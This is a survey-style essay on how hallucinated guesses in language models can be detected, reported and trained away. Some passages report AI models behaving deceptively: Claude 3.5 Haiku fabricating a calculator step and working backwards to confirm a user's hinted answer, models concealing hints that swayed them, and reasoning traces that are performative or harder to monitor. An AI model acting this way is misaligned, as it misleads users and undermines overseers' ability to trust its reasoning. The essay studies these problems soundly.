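A low score can mean that the model has little information to support its answer, or that the same answer can be worded in many ways. Semantic entropy accounts for differences in wording by grouping answers by meaning. Another score, P(True), is the probability the model assigns to "true" when asked whether its answer is correct.

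The third kind of detector is a hallucination probe, which learns from answers labelled right or wrong, unlike the two-class source probes, which learn to tell context from memory. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi et al., 2025) adapts such probes to long responses, which usually mix true and false claims. The researchers trained the probes on about 25,000 responses to trivia questions and to prompts that ask for long factual texts. In the long texts, they labelled each entity as supported or hallucinated, so a probe could show a user which name in a paragraph is doubtful. A mathematical solution has no such entities, so the researchers score it by the token with the highest hallucination score.

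"Supported" here means only that evidence backs the claim, so a nationality guessed correctly from a name counts as supported.

### Which answers should each signal catch?

Unstable guesses should be the easiest to catch. If nothing in the weights makes Ohio more likely than Virginia, the sampled answers will vary and each will have a low probability.

Both of these signals should miss a confident cue-based guess. If the form of the name Hirashima Hideyoshi gives "Japan" a probability of 95 percent, nearly every sample will be "Japan", just as nearly every sample for Astrid Lindgren will be "Sweden". Other cue-based guesses are less confident, and for some that Saynova and colleagues collected, a different answer could come up in most of the random draws.

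*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* suggests semantic entropy as a safety check for medical use and treats answers that agree as more trustworthy. That is reasonable on average, but the check would pass a guess based on a strong association, such as one between a symptom and a common disease.

Blended answers fall in between. In *Stochastic Chameleons*, answers such as "Japanese", which ranked first because of an unrelated sentence, had an average probability of only about 25 percent, so sampling would often produce a different answer. But when an irrelevant detail dominates, it will dominate in every sample, because the prompt stays the same.

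Hidden states could reveal more, since Gemma and Claude have features that distinguish familiar from unfamiliar names. A probe that detects this distinction should catch the answer "Japan" about an invented person even if all the samples agree. It should do worse on guesses about familiar subjects, such as when Claude wrongly credited a paper to Andrej Karpathy.

### Wrong answers that repeat

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) tests detectors on the weak point of sampling, "self-consistent errors", in which a model gives the same wrong answer in sample after sample. All four types of detector had serious trouble with them. Larger models made fewer inconsistent errors but as many self-consistent ones, or more. The errors that are hardest to detect therefore make up a larger share of the total as models grow.

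Some of these errors have a source, such as a misconception repeated in the training data. The study's proposed remedy adds evidence from a second model's hidden states, because different models often make different self-consistent errors. This may work less well for cue-based guesses than the study's overall results suggest. Two models trained on similar text have probably learned the same associations between names and countries, so they may well make the same guess.

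Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, found a similar weakness in the hidden states. They separate hallucinations with no basis in the model's knowledge from those caused by a misleading association. Hallucinations of the second kind have hidden states that largely overlap with those of correct answers, and standard detectors fail on them. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling something and reveal much less about whether the result is true.

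This seems to conflict with Saynova and colleagues' finding that cue-based guesses and recall look different inside GPT-2 XL, but their guesses were about invented people, for whom the model had nothing to recall. A model can also answer by association about a real person, as when it links the computer scientist Sarita Adve with the Association for Computing Machinery and names the wrong academic society. Such an answer may involve real recall of the wrong thing. If so, a probe could catch a guess about an invented person such as Hirashima Hideyoshi but miss the wrong answer about Adve.

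Confidence can be a poor warning sign when a model is given a misleading document. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini rewrite supporting passages for 3,000 questions to include plausible falsehoods. Three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters then answered each question 15 times. On questions that a model mostly answered correctly without a passage but mostly got wrong with a false one, its estimated uncertainty stayed low with the false passage and was often lower than without it. The uncertainty should have risen, because the passage contradicted what the model had learned.

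In the paper's opening example, Qwen2.5-7B reads a passage saying that an "Oliver Trump" won the 2024 US presidential election. The score of its most likely first token rises from about 31 to 45, and it repeats the false name. The answer comes from the false passage, so it isn't a guess. But it shows that a high probability means only strong support for a word, which can come from a misleading cue as well as from a fact.

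### Fourteen methods on the same errors

Kim and colleagues ran 14 published methods on the errors they had sorted with the rewording test. Some only detect errors, and others also try to correct them. The methods received only the original question, not the paraphrases or the labels. Seven of the methods detect errors by estimating some form of uncertainty. The table shows the average share of each kind of error that these seven missed.

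| Label | Labels from answer-only instructions | Labels when "I don't know" is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | 34% | 50% |
| Misrecalled answer | 36% | 36% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 23% | 31% |

With the first set of labels, the detectors missed confabulations about as often as misrecalled answers. The difference appears in the second column, which keeps only the confabulations that persisted when the model was invited to say "I don't know", about one in nine of the original set. The detectors missed half of these, which fits the expectation that a guess is hardest to catch when the model gives it with steady confidence.

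Results varied widely across methods. The average miss rate for confabulations rose from 34 percent, with a standard deviation across methods of 26 percentage points, to 50 percent, with a standard deviation of 34, so the rise could depend on a few methods. Miss rates also leave out false alarms, so a detector that flagged every answer would have a miss rate of zero but be useless.

Kim and colleagues criticise detectors for flagging expressed uncertainty more readily than confident errors, since a reader who sees "I don't know" needs no further warning. The criticism is fair for replies that contain those words. But the uncertainty label can also cover a question that the model first answered with a confident invention, and a detector should flag that answer.

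Methods that read uncertainty from the wording of the output were the worst at catching confabulations, which contain no hint of doubt. Methods that use internal signals were the best, and they caught confabulations more often than misrecalled answers. This agrees with Cheang and colleagues' conclusion that hidden states mostly reflect whether a model is recalling something, which should make a missing fact easier to detect than a fact recalled in the wrong place. The evidence is thin, however, because only four methods use internal signals, and two of them also belong to another group.

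Correcting the errors was much harder than detecting them. Among the errors they detected, the uncertainty-based methods corrected about 30 percent of the misrecalled answers and 4 percent of the confabulations. Only the methods that bring in outside knowledge corrected a meaningful share of confabulations, about 20 percent, which is still low for methods meant to supply the missing fact. Kim and colleagues suggest checking whether the added material contains that fact.

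### Benchmarks that give the answer away

Many published detectors report much better results than these. Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested 22 methods on six benchmarks to find out how much of that success is real. They ran all 22 on Llama-3.3-70B and a few on 11 other open models.

Four of the six benchmarks put ready-made answers, correct and hallucinated, into the text the model reads. A detector can then succeed by using differences in wording between the two kinds of answer. Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested this with a score that compares only the words of the answers and doesn't use a language model. On HaluEval, one of the most popular benchmarks, the score reached an AUROC of 0.98. Their probe reached 0.96 on the same benchmark, but only 0.62 when the model wrote the responses itself. Cherukuri and Varshney's high scores on HaluEval's short answers may also come from differences in wording.

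The other two benchmarks contain responses that models wrote freely and people or another model later labelled. On one of them, HaluBench, supervised probes (those trained on labelled examples) scored 0.91 with Llama-3.3-70B and averaged 0.88 across all 12 models. Most methods that need no labels did much worse. SelfCheckGPT scored 0.54, average log-probability 0.56, and several methods based on hidden states between 0.5 and 0.7.

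The probes' success is less impressive than it looks, because the word-comparison score reached 0.77 on HaluBench, and that score is probably a fairer baseline than chance.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu report that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, where a response is correct if the supplied documents support it. However, their detailed results list one method at 0.78, which is outside that range. The methods still generally failed, and the researchers call the benchmark unsolved.

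Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, did far better on it, with AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.89. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model that did not write the response reads the documents, the question and the response.
2. The researchers average its hidden states over the tokens of the response, at one layer near the middle.
3. They compress the average to 512 numbers.
4. A simple classifier turns these into the probability that the documents do not support the response.

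Training set size is a likely reason for the gap. Rathmayr and colleagues trained on 15,090 labelled responses, while Hussain and Kantarcioglu had about 400, with up to 49,164 numbers describing each one. A probe with so many inputs and so few examples can easily memorise its training set. Without the compression or some other restraint, Rathmayr and colleagues' own probes fitted the training data almost perfectly but scored only 0.79 to 0.85 on new responses. When the researchers asked the reading models whether a response contained anything unsupported, the models scored between 0.42 and 0.73.

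RAGTruth's responses come from six models released by 2023, none of which is among the 12 that Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested. The 12 models therefore seem to have processed answers that other models generated. In that case, their hidden states could show whether a text fits the documents, but not whether the model that generated it had guessed. This matters less to Rathmayr and colleagues, who want to check responses from any model, including closed ones. Their probe might well catch a blended answer that no document supports. But if the prompt contains only a question, the probe has no documents to compare the answer with.

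Whether probes are better than output probabilities is also less settled than the HaluBench scores suggest. Two studies tested Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and ranked the two signals in opposite order:

| Study | Output probability | Best probe |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Roy and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.67 |

In the second study, *Detection Without Correction* (2026), Roy, Misra and colleagues read the hidden state just before the answer and at the next few tokens, while Zhou and colleagues' best probe for this model read the last token, after the whole answer. A reading taken before the answer lets a system look something up before it writes anything, but Roy and colleagues' probe scored only 0.63 there.

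On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, Zhou and colleagues found a much larger gap for the same model, with the best probe scoring 0.79 and output probability 0.59. One would expect output probability to fail on these questions, because models assign high probability to the misconceptions they repeat.

In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) combined the available output signals into one strong baseline detector, then added hidden states to see how much they helped. AUROC rose by about 0.004 for open-ended answers and 0.039 for multiple-choice questions. Much of what a probe detects in hidden states is therefore also visible in the output. If confident guesses are rare among the errors, this small average gain could still include a useful improvement on them, but the figures do not separate these guesses from other errors.

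### Detecting a guess without correcting it

A probe may find a direction in the hidden states that separates wrong answers from right ones, but pushing the model along that direction may not correct the wrong answers. Roy and colleagues tried this on seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters, and none of the wrong answers became correct. They subtracted one group's average hidden state from the other's and added the result, at six different strengths, just before the answer.

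Roy and colleagues report that steering corrected none of the errors, which is a little suspicious. Kim and colleagues found that some other wording or decoding setting produced a correct answer for more than half of the errors they studied. Roy and colleagues also repeated their experiment with random sampling, which should have corrected a few answers by chance, and still found no corrections. The steering may have damaged the responses, or the scoring, which requires an exact match, may have rejected some good ones. The result is decent evidence that this kind of steering doesn't help, but we can't conclude much from it about other kinds.

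Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, studied questions about things that don't exist, such as the capital of Norlandia. From the fifth layer of Gemma 2 2B onwards, a probe perfectly separated 50 such questions from 50 about real things (AUROC 1.0). The model still made up answers to about 70 percent of the questions about nonexistent things.

The perfect score partly reflects easy examples. A name like "Norlandia" looks invented, and the length of its vector before the first layer was enough to classify 83 percent of the questions correctly. But one component of the model also separated obscure real subjects from famous ones almost perfectly (0.993), so the signal doesn't come only from strange spelling.

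Galeone and colleagues then added the detection direction, which separates the average hidden states of invented and real subjects, and the model declined less often. To find a direction that does control refusals, they used the weights that turn hidden states into words, and contrasted openings such as "cannot" with openings such as "The". This refusal direction was nearly perpendicular to the detection direction (cosine −0.06) and to a second detection direction that they built from cautious and confident opening words (cosine 0.12).

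They got their best results by turning this second direction 15 degrees towards refusal:

d_new = cos(15°) × d_detect + sin(15°) × d_refuse

Here d_refuse is the part of the refusal direction that is perpendicular to d_detect. The researchers tested the new direction on 115 further questions:

| Questions | Declined without steering | Declined with steering |
|---|---|---|
| 30 with obviously invented names | 40% | 73% |
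| 30 with plausible inventions ("Who signed the Treaty of Valmora?") | 13% | 60% |

The model wrongly declined only one more of the 55 questions about real things than before. The rotation may explain little of the improvement. The second detection direction already makes openings like "Unfortunately" more likely, and in an earlier test on 20 invented subjects, the model refused 85 percent of the time with the unrotated direction and 90 percent with the rotated one. The larger test compares the rotated direction only with no steering.

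Steering towards a refusal can work because the same reply suits every question the model cannot answer, so the same vector can be added whether the question is about Norlandia or the Treaty of Valmora. Correct answers differ from question to question, and a single vector cannot supply Rod Steiger's name for a question about the Academy Awards and a protein's name for a question about a cancer drug. At best, it could help the model use facts it has already stored, which might correct some misrecalled answers. It cannot supply a fact that is missing from the weights, and in Norlandia's case no fact exists, so declining is the right answer.

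A refusal produced this way still needs checking, because Kazei's pushes often changed only how Qwen's reply began.

### How many alarms are right?

A detector also has to cope with the fact that most answers are fine. Suppose 5 percent of a model's answers are wrong guesses, and a detector catches 80 percent of them while falsely flagging 10 percent of the other answers. Out of 1,000 answers:

- 50 are wrong guesses, of which the detector flags 40 and misses 10.
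- 950 are not, and the detector flags 95 of them by mistake.

Only 40 of the 135 alarms are right, or about 30 percent. In general,

share of alarms that are right = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false-alarm rate × (1 − prevalence))

The assumed 5 percent is not unusually low. Gemini 4 Carbon answered about that share of questions wrong on Artificial Analysis' deliberately difficult test, and not all of its wrong answers were guesses. If 20 percent of the answers were wrong guesses, two thirds of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

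The assumed detector is also better than most real ones. If the scores of good and bad answers follow two bell curves of equal width, its AUROC is about 0.93. The table shows results for weaker detectors that still catch 80 percent of the wrong guesses, again at a prevalence of 5 percent.

| AUROC | Good answers falsely flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | 10% | 30% |
| 0.90 | 17% | 20% |
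| 0.75 | 46% | 8% |

Supervised probes reach an AUROC of about 0.90 on HaluBench and RAGTruth, and output probabilities typically reach 0.75 on trivia questions.

Rathmayr and colleagues saw the effect in their own results. Across all of RAGTruth, where 35 percent of responses contain something unsupported, their probes had an F1 of 0.74 to 0.76. On responses from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, where the rate was about 10 percent, the F1 of their largest probe fell to about 0.40. If recall were 80 percent, that F1 would mean only 27 percent of the alarms were right. A company that tunes a detector on an error-prone model and then switches to a better one should expect a similar drop, and would at least have to choose a new threshold.

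Whether 30 percent is good enough depends on what the system does with a flagged answer. If it declines to answer, it withholds 95 good answers to avoid 40 wrong guesses. If it looks the answer up instead, the false alarms only take extra time. Checking the 135 flagged answers would cover 40 of the 50 wrong guesses, compared with about seven if 135 answers were checked at random. But the lookup may not find the fact. If all 40 wrong guesses were confabulations, and outside knowledge corrected them at the rate that Kim and colleagues measured, only eight would end up correct.

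## Can the model's own account reveal a guess?

Someone without a detector can ask the model where its answer came from. The reply, a source report, is more text from the same model, so it could also be a guess. How much to trust it depends on how the model produces it.

### What a source report depends on

*Context or Knowledge* examines this in four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, two from the OLMo family and two from Qwen. The researchers started from 155 well-known facts, such as capitals, chemical symbols and the authors of books. The model reads a one-sentence document, answers a question and then has to name its source, replying "context" for the document or "knowledge" for what it already knew. Its instructions tell it to follow a relevant document even if the document contradicts what it knows. For the capital of France, the replies normally look like this:

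| Document | Answer | Source report |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital of France is Paris." | Paris | Context |
| "The capital of France is Tokyo." | Tokyo | Context |
| "The capital of Canada is Ottawa." | Paris | Knowledge |
| "Snow melted slowly on the hills." | Paris | Knowledge |

The researchers edited the model's cache to find out what the reports depend on. Each attention sublayer computes a key and a value for every token. The key determines how strongly later tokens attend to that token, and the value is the information they take from it. The model stores both in the cache to avoid recomputing them. They depend on all the text before the token, so the word "Paris" leaves different keys and values after a sentence about France than after one about snow.

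The researchers made their edits after the model had answered but before they asked about the source. This let them test three explanations:

1. The model looks at the document again and checks whether it supports the answer.
2. The model compares the answer with its stored knowledge.
3. The model reads a trace that it left in the cache while answering.

The first explanation does not seem to be enough, because changing the document did not change the model's report. The researchers let the model read that the capital was Tokyo and answer "Tokyo". When they then deleted the document from the cache or replaced it with an irrelevant one, the model still reported "context". These edits changed 0 percent of the reports in all four models, although the models could quote the replacement document. Adding a supporting document after the model had answered from memory made no difference either.

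The researchers then paired runs in which a model had given the same answer to the same question after different documents. They copied the cached keys and values for the question and answer from one run into the other. In all four models, 100 percent of the reports changed to match the run that supplied the cache. The document, the answer and the model's stored knowledge had stayed the same, so the first two explanations can't fully account for the reports. When the researchers used Wikipedia paragraphs instead of single sentences, 97 to 100 percent of the reports matched the run that supplied the cache.

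In the two smaller models, they also steered the values of the question and answer along the average difference between runs with a supporting document and runs with an irrelevant one. Steering at three times the natural size of that difference reversed 98.9 to 100 percent of the reports, while random changes of the same size reversed at most 1.1 percent. At the natural size, most reports stayed the same.

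Another experiment gives better evidence. The researchers copied only the part of the keys and values that lies along such directions, without amplifying it, and this changed 97.9 percent of OLMo's reports and all of Qwen's. Copying everything else changed only 1.1 percent of OLMo's reports and none of Qwen's. This is strong evidence for a trace in the cache, at least for simple facts and one wording of the source question.

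### A record of use or of availability?

The researchers leave open whether the trace records which source the model used or only that a relevant document was available. Steering along the same direction while the model was still answering switched 51 to 85 percent of the answers to the other source, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris", against the model's instructions. The direction therefore has some connection with the choice of source.

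Partial transplants point more towards availability. In three of the four models, copying only the question's part of the cache changed 75 to 100 percent of the reports, while copying only the answer's part changed at most 3 percent. So much of what determines the report is in place before the model starts writing its answer. This evidence isn't decisive, because the question's part includes the token at which the model picks its first word.

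An outside reader could also have predicted every report in the table by saying "context" if the document states the answer and "knowledge" if it doesn't. The reports depend on the model's internal state, but in ordinary use a reader may learn nothing from them that isn't already in the transcript.

Studies of other kinds of self-report raise the same doubt. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) finds that a model's descriptions of its own behaviour predict what it does no better than other models' answers do. Once the researchers accounted for how models behave in general, a model's direct self-report added almost nothing to the prediction (a partial correlation of 0.04, indistinguishable from zero). *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reports that a simple probe on the input alone matched models' performance in the introspection tests it examined.

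Some evidence points the other way. *Can LLMs Introspect?* also describes an experiment that trained models to make choices using a random weight for each attribute of the options. The models' reports of these weights correlated with their actual choices at 0.50 to 0.54. The models couldn't have inferred random weights from common sense, but they may have learned them as a fact about themselves during training and later recalled it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by planting a concept directly in a model's hidden states and asking whether the model detects anything. Models can report the concept accurately, but not consistently.

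### A guess has no label

Suppose a model is given the sentence about snow and answers "South Korea" when asked for Kye Ji-Su's citizenship. If it must then label the source of that answer as either "context" or "knowledge", both labels are wrong. It would probably output "knowledge", since the sentence about snow is irrelevant to the question.

*Context or Knowledge* can't confirm this, because the researchers tested only facts that the models could recall. They also excluded runs in which the answer or the report differed from the expected one. In most conditions this removed no more than 8 percent of runs, but for OLMo-3-7B with irrelevant documents it removed nearly a fifth, mainly refusals. The filter is sensible in a study of mechanism, because each edit then starts from a known report, but it means that the 100 percent figure doesn't measure how often source reports are true.

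The obvious next step would be to let the model reply "I guessed". Nobody seems to have published such a test. The closest is *Knowing Without Naming* (2026), in which models had to supply a word and could instead reply that they didn't know it, or that it was on the tip of their tongue. The second reply should be more common when the model can recognise the right word but not produce it. The study measures this with an odds ratio:

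OR = (odds of "tip of the tongue" if the model recognises the word) / (odds if it does not)

A ratio of 1 means the reply carries no information. When the researchers asked after rejecting a wrong answer, the ratio was 1.06, with a 95 percent interval from 0.75 to 1.50. In a new conversation it was 0.90 (0.74 to 1.09). Models that used the label more often discriminated somewhat better, so the result may not hold for every model. Still, the result gives little reason to expect that adding "I guessed" to the options would be enough.

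Asking for a confidence rating avoids the need for a label. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues traced how Google's Gemma 3 27B rates its answers to trivia questions in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), and found a mechanism much like the source trace. The model evaluates its answer before anyone asks for a rating, and stores the result in the hidden state at the line break after the answer. When they replaced this state with one from a low-confidence answer, the rating fell, even though the question and answer were the same.

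The ratings are more than a restatement of the model's output probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10 percent of the variation in the ratings, while the hidden state at the line break explained 38 percent. Changing the hidden state just before the answer, where the model picks its first word, had no effect on the rating. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the rating mainly reflects how well the answer fits the question.

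The model's rating of its own answer is a poor test for a cue-based guess. "Japan" fits a question about Hirashima Hideyoshi's citizenship very well, so a high rating would not be surprising. Even for ordinary errors, the ratings were no better than the average log-probability of the answer at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

### Telling generated words from given ones

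A simpler skill is remembering who said what. Psychologists call the human version reality monitoring, which means telling what one has perceived from what one has imagined. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) tested this skill in six open models from the Gemma and Llama families. In half of the trials, the model received a pair of words and repeated the second. In the other half, it received only the first word and made up the second. It then had to say whether the second word was supplied or its own.

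When the question came straight after the word, all six models recognised 100 percent of their own words. They did less well on supplied words, and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma fell to 48 percent in one version. Miscopying the supplied word was the best predictor of an error. Some of these errors are arguably correct answers, because a model that miscopies a word has produced one of its own.

In a second experiment, the models went through a whole block of word pairs before the test began. These are the average scores, where chance is 50 percent:

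| | Supplied words | The model's own words |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 76% | 38% |
| Feedback after each reply | 57% | 57% |

Without feedback, the models credited most of their own words to the user. One version of Gemma 3 27B misattributed all of its own words in 376 of 400 runs. Feedback made the models more accurate about their own words but less accurate about the supplied ones, and their confidence no longer predicted which judgments were right.

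The task uses arbitrary words and models well behind the leading ones of 2026, but the error matters for guesses. Suppose a model guesses a customer's nationality early in a long conversation and later treats it as something the customer said. The guess then seems to have a source, and a source report of "context" would be sincere and wrong. (Guesses that the model made earlier really are part of the context by then, which makes the label even less helpful.)

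Even perfect scores wouldn't solve the main problem, which is distinguishing recalled facts from guesses. A model generates both, so identifying a word as the model's own doesn't show whether it was recalled or guessed.

### Invented steps in written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a reader can look there for signs of a guess. In 2025, Anthropic researchers used attribution graphs to check whether the steps Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote were the steps it took. They compared a calculation the model can do with one it can't, the cosine of 23,423.

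| Problem | What the model wrote | What the graph showed |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of 0.64 | The correct value | The model found the square root of 64 |
| Cosine of 23,423 | A value, supposedly from a calculator | No sign of a calculation |
| Cosine of 23,423, after the user suggested a final answer of 4 | 0.8, which it then multiplied by 5 to get 4 | The model divided 4 by 5 to get 0.8 |

The model had no calculator and, without a hint, seems to have made up a value. The researchers can't rule out that it did some work the graph missed, such as favouring certain digits because cosines are often close to 1 or −1. The "can't answer" features that make the same model decline a question about Michael Batkin evidently did not stop it here.

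With the hint, the model worked backwards from the user's answer. The next step was to multiply by 5, so it chose the number that would give that answer. Two tests support this reading. When the researchers inhibited the features for 4, for 5 or for division by 5, the model moved away from 0.8. When they changed the user's suggested answer, the reasoning about the cosine consistently ended at the new suggestion, while the reasoning about the square root still reached the correct result.

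The final answer of 4 therefore came from the user. The reasoning presents it as the result of a calculation, so a user who asked for an independent check would get back their own number, falsely confirmed.

The researchers hand-picked these three prompts, tested them on a model from 2024, and had a clear idea beforehand of what they would find. The results show that a model can invent a step, but not how often it does.

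### What a reader can catch

Some of these inventions are easy to spot. Readers who know that the model has no calculator can dismiss its claim to have used one, and they can use their own to find that the cosine of 23,423 (in radians) is about 0.755, not 0.8. But nothing in the text reveals that the model worked backwards, since 5 × 0.8 does equal 4. A reader would have to ask again with a different hint, or none, to discover that.

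Guesses about facts are harder to catch than invented calculations, because a reader can redo a multiplication, but a claim like "Kye Ji-Su is a citizen of South Korea" has no steps to redo. If the model's reasoning includes something like "the name sounds Korean", the reader knows what the answer is based on. How much this helps depends on how often models write down the basis for their guesses.

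No study appears to have counted how often a model's own account reveals a guess. The nearest evidence comes from experiments with planted hints, which, like names, can push a model towards an answer without establishing it. *Reasoning for No Reason*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes an experiment in which Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to wrong answers. The hints swayed the models, but the models often didn't mention them in their reasoning. In its summary of the evidence, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that models acknowledge hints in only a minority of their reasoning texts. It also describes an older experiment in which the correct answer came first in every example in the prompt. The models picked up the pattern but generally gave other reasons when asked to explain their choices.

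If models admit guesses about as rarely as they admit hints, the lack of an admission is only weak evidence that an answer isn't a guess. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are guesses, and the reasoning admits 30 percent of them and never admits one falsely. The reader catches 15, which leaves 35 guesses among the other 985 answers. The chance that an answer with no admission is a guess has fallen only from 5 percent to 3.6 percent. The 30 percent is an assumption, and the true figure for names could be higher, because using a planted hint can look like cheating, which a model may have learned not to mention, while reasoning from a name isn't improper.

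Written reasoning may also come too late to explain the answer. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, conclude from probes and steering that models trained to follow instructions often settle on an answer before they write any reasoning. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found that nine open models often settled on an answer at a different point from where the text reached it, and that the reasoning usually continued after the model had settled. A model that has guessed a nationality from a name could then write plausible biography as its reasoning, which would give a reader more reason to trust the guess.

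The reasoning can also be better than the answer. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026), Qwen3-32B changed its answer under pressure from a user in 12 percent of cases on one set of questions. In about half of those cases, its reasoning still reached the correct answer. A reader can catch this kind of error by checking whether the final answer follows from the reasoning, but that check can't reveal a guess that the reasoning supports.

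Readers may have less of this evidence in the future. OpenAI researchers found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that base models that predict text better are also better at reasoning without writing anything down. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

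## Does training for honesty stop the guessing?

Developers can also try to train models not to guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that much current practice trains them to guess instead, because the tests developers use to compare models reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, their paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

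Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". If a model has probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average, so guessing gives a higher expected score than declining whenever p is above zero. This holds even for a birthday picked at random, where p is 1/365. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer with made-up details.

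They propose that wrong answers should cost points. The test sets a confidence threshold t and deducts t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer, so the expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying this by 1 − t, which is positive, leaves p − t. Answering therefore beats declining exactly when p is greater than t.

Suppose a model is 30 percent confident and the threshold is 0.75, which makes the penalty 3 points. (The paper prints 2 for this threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

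- Ordinary grading: 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 0 = +0.3
- With the penalty: 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8

Some school exams have long deducted points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want each question to state its confidence threshold, and they want this change made to established benchmarks rather than through more special tests for hallucination. If the threshold is hidden, a higher penalty favors models that answer less readily. If the question states the threshold, one model can do best at every threshold by adjusting how readily it answers, and researchers can check whether it makes that adjustment.

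### Objections to the incentive argument

Guessing can't start with the incentive, because GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI trained only to continue text, already guessed countries from names. Kalai and colleagues likewise attribute the origin of made-up answers to ordinary training on text, and use the incentive to explain why such answers survive later training. They also reject the common view that hallucination is inevitable, since a program with a table of known answers and a calculator could say "I don't know" to any other question.

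A more serious objection is that listing grading rules doesn't show that they shape the models. Two experiments partly address this by using right-or-wrong grading directly as a training reward. In *TruthRL* (2025), the model soon almost never declined to answer. *KARL* (2026) reports the same effect, along with a rise in accuracy. Such rewards can therefore produce guessing. It is harder to establish how strongly benchmark scores influence developers' choice of rewards.

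Penalties may also leave a frequent guesser at the top of the ranking, because a model that knows more can offset more wrong guesses with correct answers. Artificial Analysis' net score deducts one point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.5. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Claude Fable 5 came first on this score but only 15th on a measure of how well models avoid wrong answers when they lack the right one.

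My main doubt about the rule would be the same for any test-taker: it works only if p is accurate.

The formula assumes that the model's confidence matches its accuracy. If the model is 95 percent confident in a wrong guess, it will give that answer at any threshold below 95 percent. Kalai and colleagues reprint a chart showing that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards.

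### What fine-tuning teaches about missing facts

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, such as questions with the desired answers. If those answers contain facts that the model has not stored, the model may learn to give specific answers that its stored knowledge doesn't support. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) tested this by varying the share of unfamiliar facts in the fine-tuning data. Models learned these facts much more slowly than examples that agreed with their stored knowledge, and their tendency to hallucinate rose linearly as they learned them. Kalai and colleagues add that hallucinations can fall before they rise, which suggests that stopping early would avoid some of the harm.

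*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes two later findings about the cause. A fine-tuned model answers unfamiliar questions by imitating the responses paired with unfamiliar questions in its fine-tuning data. Newly learned answers also become more likely in unrelated contexts. Both could be true, and the second could produce blended answers.

One remedy is to leave unfamiliar facts out of the fine-tuning data. *Gradual Learning* (2024) cites research in which fine-tuning a model on questions it could probably already answer correctly improved its accuracy on new questions and preserved its earlier knowledge. If models imitate the responses paired with unfamiliar questions in training, another remedy is to make those responses "I don't know".

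Refusal training aims to make a model decline questions instead of guessing. *TIAR* (2026) describes a version by Cheng and colleagues (2024), who collected several answers to each question and trained the model to prefer "I don't know" among them. Meta similarly trained Llama 3 to decline questions it had answered confidently and wrongly.

It is hard to choose which questions a model should be trained to refuse. If developers pick the ones it gets wrong, a model that guesses languages from names would learn to decline the question about Daniel Ceccaldi but keep answering the one about Jean Marais, even though it guessed both answers.

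Refusal training could still stop some guesses that the model would not describe as guesses. Gemma and Claude 3.5 Haiku have features for unfamiliar names. A model that learns to decline when such features are active would also decline when its guess is right. This training would help less with familiar subjects such as Andrej Karpathy.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to a question, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The grader can score "I don't know" between a right and a wrong answer, typically giving 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) traces this three-way reward back to Godin and colleagues (2019), before modern chat models.

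A common training method, GRPO, compares each response's reward r with the rewards of the other responses to the same question:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely. *TruthRL* gives the example of a group with two responses, one that declines and one that makes something up. Right-or-wrong grading gives both −1, so the model learns nothing from the comparison. Three-way grading gives 0 for declining and −1 for making something up. Subtracting the mean of −0.5 and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.5 gives them advantages of +1 and −1. In the experiments, the model trained with the three-way reward still declined at a meaningful rate.

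*KARL* found that the same kind of reward can make models decline too often early in training and never recover. Once a model declines in every response to a question, all the rewards are equal and the model stops learning from that question.

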